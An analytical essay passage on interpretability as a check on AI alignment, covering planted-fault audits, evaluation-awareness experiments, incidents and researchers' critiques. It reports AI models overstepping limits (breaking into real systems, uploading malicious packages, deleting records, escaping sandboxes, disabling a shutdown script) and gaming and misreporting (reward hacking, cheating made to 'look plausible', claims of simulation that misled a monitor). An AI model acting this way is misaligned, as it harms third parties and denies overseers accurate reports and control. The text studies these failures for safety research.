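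### Whether the results carry over to natural faults

Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of those in real models. Some features of these games make the faults easier to find. Researchers usually plant them with brief, narrow training, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's internals. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more widely through the model. In most of the games the investigators also know there is something to find, whereas an auditor of a new model has to decide when to stop looking.

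Other features make planted faults harder to detect than real ones. A red team that wants to win trains its model to resist questioning, which doesn't happen when a fault is accidental. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, so its written reasoning contains no plan to find. A real model that decided to underperform might reveal its plan there, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which Taylor and colleagues' models could not do.

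AuditBench suggests that the way researchers plant a fault may matter more for the score than the choice of method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the version that was easiest to audit and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. That difference of 29 points is larger than the 22.5 points that separated the best tool from no tool. On the hardest version, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which way of planting faults most resembles how they arise by accident in ordinary training.

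Anthropic's own researchers also designed most of these tests. They planted the original fault, wrote the invented documents, and later used the same model to show that natural language autoencoders work. For that last test, they extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. There is little sign that they favoured their own methods, since AuditBench's results were unfavourable to interpretability and the company's researchers released its models for others to test. The greater risk is that colleagues, however honest, tend to think of similar faults and similar ways to hide them. An outside group could reduce this risk by planting its own faults in a Claude model and having Anthropic's interpretability team search for them, while also giving the team some models without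 planted faults.

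## Use on Anthropic's own models before release

In his 2025 essay, Amodei also predicted that interpretability tests would become a key part of how Anthropic clears its most capable models for release. The main evidence on this is in the company's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models on their abilities, tests and risks. The problems in these reports arose by accident, so nobody knows how many there are in total, but readers can usually tell which method found a problem and how much Anthropic relied on that method.

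### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed internal experiment is in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released five months after the essay. It followed a suspicious result in ordinary testing, where testers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it worked as a company's assistant and could do something unethical in its own interest, such as deleting files that incriminated it. The model behaved well in all 100, but in more than 80 it also remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

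The interpretability team wanted to know whether the model would have behaved as well if it had taken the scenarios as real. They looked for directions in its activations that might represent the idea of a test and suppressed them while it answered. Ten of the directions were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these had become more active on such scenarios during training, and their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The team found the other six less systematically, for instance by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. These included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

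Four more directions came from pairs of opposite statements, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The team ran the model on both and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}(P^{+}) - \mathbf{h}(P^{-}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}(P)$ stands for the activations at the end of the statement *P*. While the model was answering a scenario, they then replaced its activations **h** at every position in the text with

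$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The team chose α by trial to get the largest effect that left the answers coherent, and threw out answers that a classifier marked as garbled. They did the same with the ten features, using each feature's own direction as **v**.

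They ran the experiment on three sets of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 is the older model that they used for comparison:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour with the most effective direction suppressed | Misbehaviour by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chances to act unethically at work | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | a few percent | over 40% |
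| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

On the 100 workplace scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most of the directions, the misbehaviour rate rose to between 1 and 5 percent or stayed at zero. When the team suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, the model never misbehaved in about a thousand runs, so the increase probably wasn't caused just by disturbing the model.

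In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered model emphatically refused and said nothing about a test. When the team suppressed one of the directions, the model did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. Nothing in the original transcript suggested that awareness of a test had influenced the refusal. This is the best evidence that the internal method found something outside testing had missed.

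There are two less interesting explanations. The disturbance may have made the model worse at reasoning, so that it took whatever action was available without thinking. Or the directions might mix the idea of a test with the idea of good behaviour, so that suppressing one would suppress the other. Anthropic thought this second explanation unlikely, because the pairs of statements are not about right and wrong, but could not rule it out.

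The team also tried the method in 50 longer simulated conversations and got a similar result. Suppressing some of the directions made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own and never behaved worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Suppression increased misbehaviour more in a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training, sometimes to above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that the improvement during training was partly genuine and partly due to the model learning to recognise tests.

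The experiment therefore affected the overall verdict, mostly by making it more favourable. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* pointed out that the model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. That is useful evidence, though it comes from a few hundred scenarios of the kind testers had thought of. Behavioural tests had revealed the awareness, and researchers used interpretability to estimate how much it affected the model's behaviour. The estimate is rough, because they tuned the strength of the suppression by hand and a direction they failed to find might have had a larger effect.

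Without such a method, developers may have to discard tests. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that it also recognised the tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

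### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

By February 2026 interpretability played a small part in Anthropic's formal argument that its models were safe. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous aims, that the alignment assessment had found none, and that the model wasn't capable of undermining that assessment. Its evidence for the last claim included "exploratory interpretability investigations", along with the model's unreliability on complex tasks, its awareness of tests, measurements of its ability to commit sabotage, checks on whether its written reasoning was faithful, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The word "exploratory" suggests that the company did not want its argument to depend much on the interpretability work.

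Anthropic used internal methods more systematically on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the system card, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then estimated which features had most influenced a given action. The features they examined included ones they labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later part of training and checked them for features related to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

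This is closer to the detector in the 2027 goal than the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is, because it can pick out a suspicious transcript that nobody has read. It can still find only the kinds of problems the team already had in mind. Its value also depends on how many transcripts it flags that someone reading the text would have missed.

The clearest published example comes from one of Anthropic's system cards and is mentioned in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report. An agent that had cheated on a task reasoned about human review and widened a confidence interval so that its solution would "look plausible". Features for strategic manipulation were active at the time. The card is probably Mythos Preview's, because the feature label matches one from that model. The features make it more likely that the agent meant to mislead, but the plan was already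 visible in its written reasoning.

People discovered another serious problem in Mythos Preview from its output. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of the model's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

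According to the same post, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair this and other faults. Such an accident makes what a model writes less trustworthy, so auditors have more reason to look at its activations.

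### A dated target for interpretability

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the roadmap's entries are "public goals" and not commitments. He also read the policy as containing almost no firm commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. If he is right, no interpretability finding can block a release.

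The first roadmap set a dated target for interpretability. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its past entries, gives the full wording. By 1 October 2026, the company would carry out systematic alignment assessments of its models using interpretability and other methods. It would aim for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and would test the whole process on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. It warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

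This target was much easier than the 2027 goal in one respect, because a single useful finding that behavioural tests had missed would arguably have met it, whereas the 2027 goal requires detecting most problems. It was also stricter, because interpretability had to add something to the other tests. Anthropic didn't connect the two, so it is better to treat the target as a separate, narrower goal.

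Anthropic retired the target on 19 October 2026, 18 days after it was due. It wrote that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that interpretability evidence appeared in all recent system cards, which presumably include the one for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It did not say whether interpretability had met the most demanding part of the target, which was to provide signal beyond behavioural methods.

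Anthropic got a clearer answer on another goal in the same archive. It had aimed to build an automated system that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the outsiders it pays to find them through bug bounties. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic declared the goal complete. A similar comparison for interpretability could have counted the problems that investigators found with and without access to the model's activations.

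The company said it was retiring the alignment goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would be most effective. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it could not achieve it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it retired the alignment goal for that reason. The remaining goals have dates from December 2026 to July 2027 and cover security, automated investigation of attacks, records of internal AI development, and policy proposals, but none mentions interpretability.

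In its roadmap, Anthropic expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time its systems can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. The audits need not use interpretability, so the only dated public goal Anthropic still has for interpretability is the one in Amodei's essay.

### Risk reports and METR's reviews

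Each system card covers one model. In its risk reports, which it has published every few months since February 2026, Anthropic argues more broadly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), began its argument about sabotage with the same two claims as the Opus 4.6 report, one about prior expectations and one about the alignment assessment. Of the two, interpretability could strengthen or undermine the alignment assessment.

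In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed a model more capable than its best public one. Companies can use such models internally long before releasing them, so a check done only before release comes too late for some of the risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the 186-page document moderately reassuring, mainly because Anthropic admitted many things it did not have to.

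METR has reviewed several of these arguments from outside, starting with a pilot report in October 2025. Anthropic said at the time that METR and an internal review team had both endorsed its estimate of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received unredacted text and other material, and reviewed two successive versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. According to PulseAugur, which publishes machine-written summaries, METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

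METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, was more critical. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. But that section covers the dangers of very fast research, not misalignment, so the criticism does not count against the alignment assessment. The concern about evaluation awareness is more relevant here, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment was an attempt to address it. Reviewers who rely on the company for evidence cannot easily repeat such an experiment, because it requires access to the model's activations.

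### Incidents that the audits missed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

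AI agents carried out that search by reading transcripts, and they missed one case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The earliest was from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any internal method had flagged any of them.

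In all four incidents a model had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic's instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly and left a connection open. The models responded in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
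- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted some.
- An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test kept it running. It then broke into a machine that belonged to someone else.

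When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built a simulated version of the test and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 percent. These rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models is hard to reconcile with the June assessment.

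Anthropic identified two faults behind the incidents. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. Behavioural tests had already found milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business although it had called the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic could therefore fairly say that it had detected the faults, but it acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Detecting a fault without learning how serious it is would not have prevented the harm.

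Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises designed to teach the model to accept its limits, for example by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for stopping, and another version without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers this a mistake. A more sensitive measurement, based on the model's activations or on better test scenarios, might have changed the decision.

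The incidents are only a partial test of interpretability, because Anthropic ran no checks of any kind on most of these transcripts at the time. It monitored evaluations mainly through an automated review of samples afterwards. Three of the incidents are a fairer test, since researchers later examined the transcripts with every method they had and knew which ones contained the fault.

### What the activations added afterwards

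The investigators mainly wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation, as it repeatedly said. In July Anthropic largely took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, which is close to the error Amodei had warned about in 2025.

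The strongest evidence against the model's account was behavioural. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1 percent. The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and inserted stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, it then acknowledged that the target might be real, but it took actions outside the test environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet deterred it from the original plan.

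Two internal methods also gave weak evidence that the model may have doubted its own statements that its surroundings were simulated. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word. It matched activations to words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of positions in the sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, and at 8.2 percent in comparable text. Natural language autoencoders gave descriptions suggesting that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model had called it simulated, although the nearby text contained no such doubt. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the description referred to a real one.

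The figure of 44 out of 234, or 19 percent, cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the same descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation. Natural language autoencoders can also invent things, and if they do so in a fifth of cases, that alone could account for the result.

The researchers also questioned the model during replays of the incident and looked for descriptions of it making excuses for itself. Only 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4 percent, met their threshold. Anthropic noted that the model was writing an argument for its position, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply summarize the text. In the unreleased research model, 10 of 210 similar answers contained the signal, while the answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped had no reliable trace of it. This comparison is more useful, but a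 signal that appears in 5 percent of cases could easily be missing from a small comparison group by chance.

Anthropic called the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. Its researchers most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they had the most experience interpreting these. A year and a half after the essay, they gave methods that examine the model's internals less weight than the model's own words, even in a case where they had concluded that those words were unreliable.

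The performance of the automated monitors is a better argument for internal methods. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, part of the system described in its August risk report. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

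A detector that works on activations might not be persuaded in this way, though hiding the reasoning from the monitor also helped a great deal. Some of Anthropic's existing safeguards may already use activations. The company refers to "probe classifier scores" for the tools that block dangerous hacking requests, and these flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each incident. Anthropic had switched the tools off for the tests because they block almost any offensive exercise. They react to hacking whether or not the model has permission for it, so they could not have distinguished a misaligned model from one following instructions.

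On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

### The newest models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest models on 9 November. They are two versions of the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. The company assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It based this on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability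 research. Interpretability is now one of four regular kinds of evidence, which is a real change since the essay, but it is not clear that the assessment would have been different without it.

Behaviour improved greatly from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the model, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

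But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The obvious way to find out how much of the improvement depends on this suspicion is to suppress it, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may act as if nothing it does matters. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it thought it was in a test. In the simulated version of the July incidents, however, every model that did severe harm had first expressed the belief that the situation was in some way fake. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to find the suspicion in the model's activations and also establish how it affects the model's behaviour.

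## How researchers received the goal

Researchers argued a good deal about Amodei's essay, but few addressed the 2027 goal itself. Most responded to his larger hopes for interpretability, so their arguments bear on the goal only indirectly. The best-known reply is about something harder to achieve, although its title reads like a flat denial of the goal.

### Nanda on reliability

Neel Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in early May 2025, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and stressed that he wasn't speaking for Google DeepMind. He argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he reread the essay, he realised that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim, so he added a correction and an apology. He still objected to the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly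 reliable safeguards, and cited Amodei's essay as an example of it. He had once believed both claims.

The argument for interpretability is that a model clever enough to say whatever its developers want to hear would have much more trouble faking the computations behind its words. Nanda thought that people who argue this way hold behavioral testing to a strict standard but don't apply that standard to interpretability. He gave six reasons for not relying on interpretability, some of which are more serious problems for the 2027 goal than others.

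Three objections concern the tools. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers can misread the features they find. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network computes, so they have to measure progress with proxies of varying quality. Most of the best results also came from toy models or from language models that companies had already replaced. Nanda thought researchers could solve the problem of scale, though probably by giving much of the work to language models, which adds another source of error. Anthropic has partly done this by using automated feature checks on Claude Mythos Preview. The missing record is harder to fix, because researchers who plant a fault in a model have a record of that fault but not of the rest of the model.

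Networks seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special-case rules. Deception could be hidden in the tail, though Nanda guessed that it was in the clean part. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't interpret them. Nanda thought it would be incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, because nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of the model, or even 99.99 percent, would be enough. He was more hopeful that interpretability could show a model to be misaligned, but thought that failing to find misalignment "tells us little".

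The 2027 goal doesn't require such a proof, but a company that releases a model after a scan finds no problems is relying on the kind of result that Nanda distrusted.

Commenters on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* mostly agreed with it. One, who had experience in neuroscience, disputed the idea that neuroscientists would have worked out how the brain works if they could record every neuron and run unlimited experiments. Interpretability researchers can do both, but the commenter thought they faced the same basic obstacles and could learn more from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. Another suggested that, since it is hard to prove a model contains no deception, someone who understood 99.9 percent of the model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception might be. A third replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more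 than roughly 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain.

Nanda's standard was also much higher than the goal's. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector has a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, researchers would have to run 2,995 tests without a miss, compared with five for "more than half". Anthropic could therefore meet the 2027 goal with the models it has even if Nanda is right on every point. He also wasn't very confident in his forecast, and said he could not reason about what large numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability might discover.

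Nanda instead proposed treating interpretability as one layer of protection among several. A company might run probes that need little compute on everything a model does, and have another model read the first model's written reasoning when a probe fires. In an audit before release, it could use slower tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for anything unexpected. An inaccurate layer still helps if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. Nanda's first choice for powerful near-future systems was monitoring written reasoning, which he considered easier to make progress on.

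A researcher in AI control, which develops ways to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned, disagreed with that choice. He thought it reasonably likely that future models would reason in a form people can't read. He also doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. Another commenter thought it might, because most people would be suspicious if a model writing a cake recipe turned out to be processing advanced bioengineering concepts.

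The most optimistic reply came from a commenter who argued that interpretability doesn't need to find everything. He expected a capable model whose aims are nearly right either to hide what remains wrong or to help its developers correct it. Researchers would then only need to know whether deception in successive models was high and rising or low and falling. This would be much easier than detecting most problems, but it assumes those are the only two possibilities. The commenter admitted that the problem could become very hard if his assumptions failed.

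In September 2025, Nanda told the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". According to the host, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Nanda didn't want people to conclude that the field deserved much less money. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but didn't expect anything else to do so either.

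### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

A month before the essay, Nanda's team had reported a disappointing test of sparse autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's 30 million features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method helps with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They counted a request as harmful even if the user had disguised it with a jailbreak and the model had complied. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

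The team trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the training examples lacked. An ordinary probe uses all the activations at a given point in the model, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They expected a detector built on a few features to ignore those differences and do better on the unfamiliar examples.

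The ordinary probe did better instead, with an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

To test whether the autoencoder was losing information, the team trained an ordinary probe on its reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUC by less than 0.002 on familiar examples. On unfamiliar ones, it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original autoencoder, which would bring the probe down to about 0.95. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered for unfamiliar examples. The team could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right features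 or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few basic concepts.

The autoencoders did help once, by revealing an unexpected problem in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder helped the ordinary probe too.

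Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across a wide range of datasets, and showed that simpler methods could also discover flaws in the data. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, separately found that ordinary probes beat autoencoder features at detecting deceptive behaviour. Some evidence favours features, including a study by Anthropic researchers of requests related to biological misuse, where features had a slight advantage when the detector used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from this, perhaps because Gemma's information about harmful intent is concentrated at the end of the user's message.

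Google DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method, though they didn't call it useless. Their decision cast doubt on Anthropic's main tool at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the 2027 goal. Probes also read a model's activations, so their success is encouraging for anyone who counts them as interpretability. The test also looked for harmful requests from users, and examples of these are easier to collect than examples of faults in a model. Because thousands of labelled examples were available, the test could not show whether autoencoders are better at finding problems nobody has labelled, which was their supposed advantage. The question-mark feature is a small example of such a discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that other methods might have found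 it too.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

By the end of 2025 the team had changed its strategy more broadly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of very powerful AI. He was disappointed with the progress of the earlier, more ambitious work, including his own team's. He also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer involved this kind of behaviour.

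The team now tries to choose a measurable task that represents a real safety goal, and to start with the simplest method that might work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

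The team also criticized its own work. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders without knowing what smaller errors would allow anyone to do. Anthropic's experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a better test, and in it autoencoder features did no better than simple steering. Nanda made the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Still, the team thought sparse autoencoders were good at discovering unexpected things inside a model, and it could not rule out that full reverse engineering would eventually work. Its members disagreed about how much of the field should keep pursuing it.

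One commenter responded to the announcement by defending open-ended research. He argued that researchers can almost never say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He thought that much of AI safety research had settled for small reductions in risk, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps, and that people who take them may sincerely expect to reduce the danger a great deal. Nanda's May post had prompted a more ambitious defence from a writer who proposed that researchers learn how a model produces its intelligence in enough detail to build a new model from the parts they understood. The writer didn't expect this soon, and thought it might take an army of AI researchers.

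*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but others judge the researchers who do it against methods that don't require that work, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The post says natural language autoencoders fail in two ways, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. This is a fair account of their weaknesses, but it omits the auditing game in which they helped agents find the cause of a planted fault.

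Amodei's essay contained both approaches. His hope of fully revealing a model's inner workings is the kind of ambition Google DeepMind's team abandoned. The 2027 goal is closer to what the team now recommends, because it sets a practical result and leaves the method open. The team's change of strategy is therefore evidence against the essay's most ambitious hopes, but much weaker evidence against the 2027 goal, unless meeting that goal turns out to require the deeper understanding.

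### Hendrycks and Hiscott on the whole approach

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) went further than Nanda and argued that the field had taken the wrong approach from the beginning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years. The article begins with Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The newsletter version overstated this by saying that the decision applied to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but the version on AI Frontiers' website describes it correctly.

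They argued that a large neural network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions by adding up the activity of individual neurons. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large.

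An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty, because showing that a model has one particular fault doesn't require explaining everything else it does. But Hendrycks and Hiscott argued more persuasively that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This applies to detectors too, since a detector that has learned what deception usually looks like may miss an unusual form of it.

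They also pointed to the field's record over more than a decade:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image or text that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. In 2020 researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random numbers and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the model had learned.
- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT. With a different collection of texts the pattern disappeared.
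- In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one specific task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts did the job less well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh even in May 2025, and saliency maps are a weak example because they were never meant to uncover mechanisms. The other two cases are more worrying because researchers had explanations that looked right until they tried them on slightly different data. A detector could easily fail in the same way.

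As an alternative, they recommended representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop this method, which they reported had made models more honest and harder to attack. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 came four months after their article and is probably the best counterexample to its pessimism. But some of the directions Anthropic suppressed came from comparing activations for pairs of opposite statements, which is the kind of method they recommended. They also noted that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active without following a thought neuron by neuron, so Amodei's comparison supported their approach. His goal refers only to "interpretability", so a tool of the kind they recommended could meet it.

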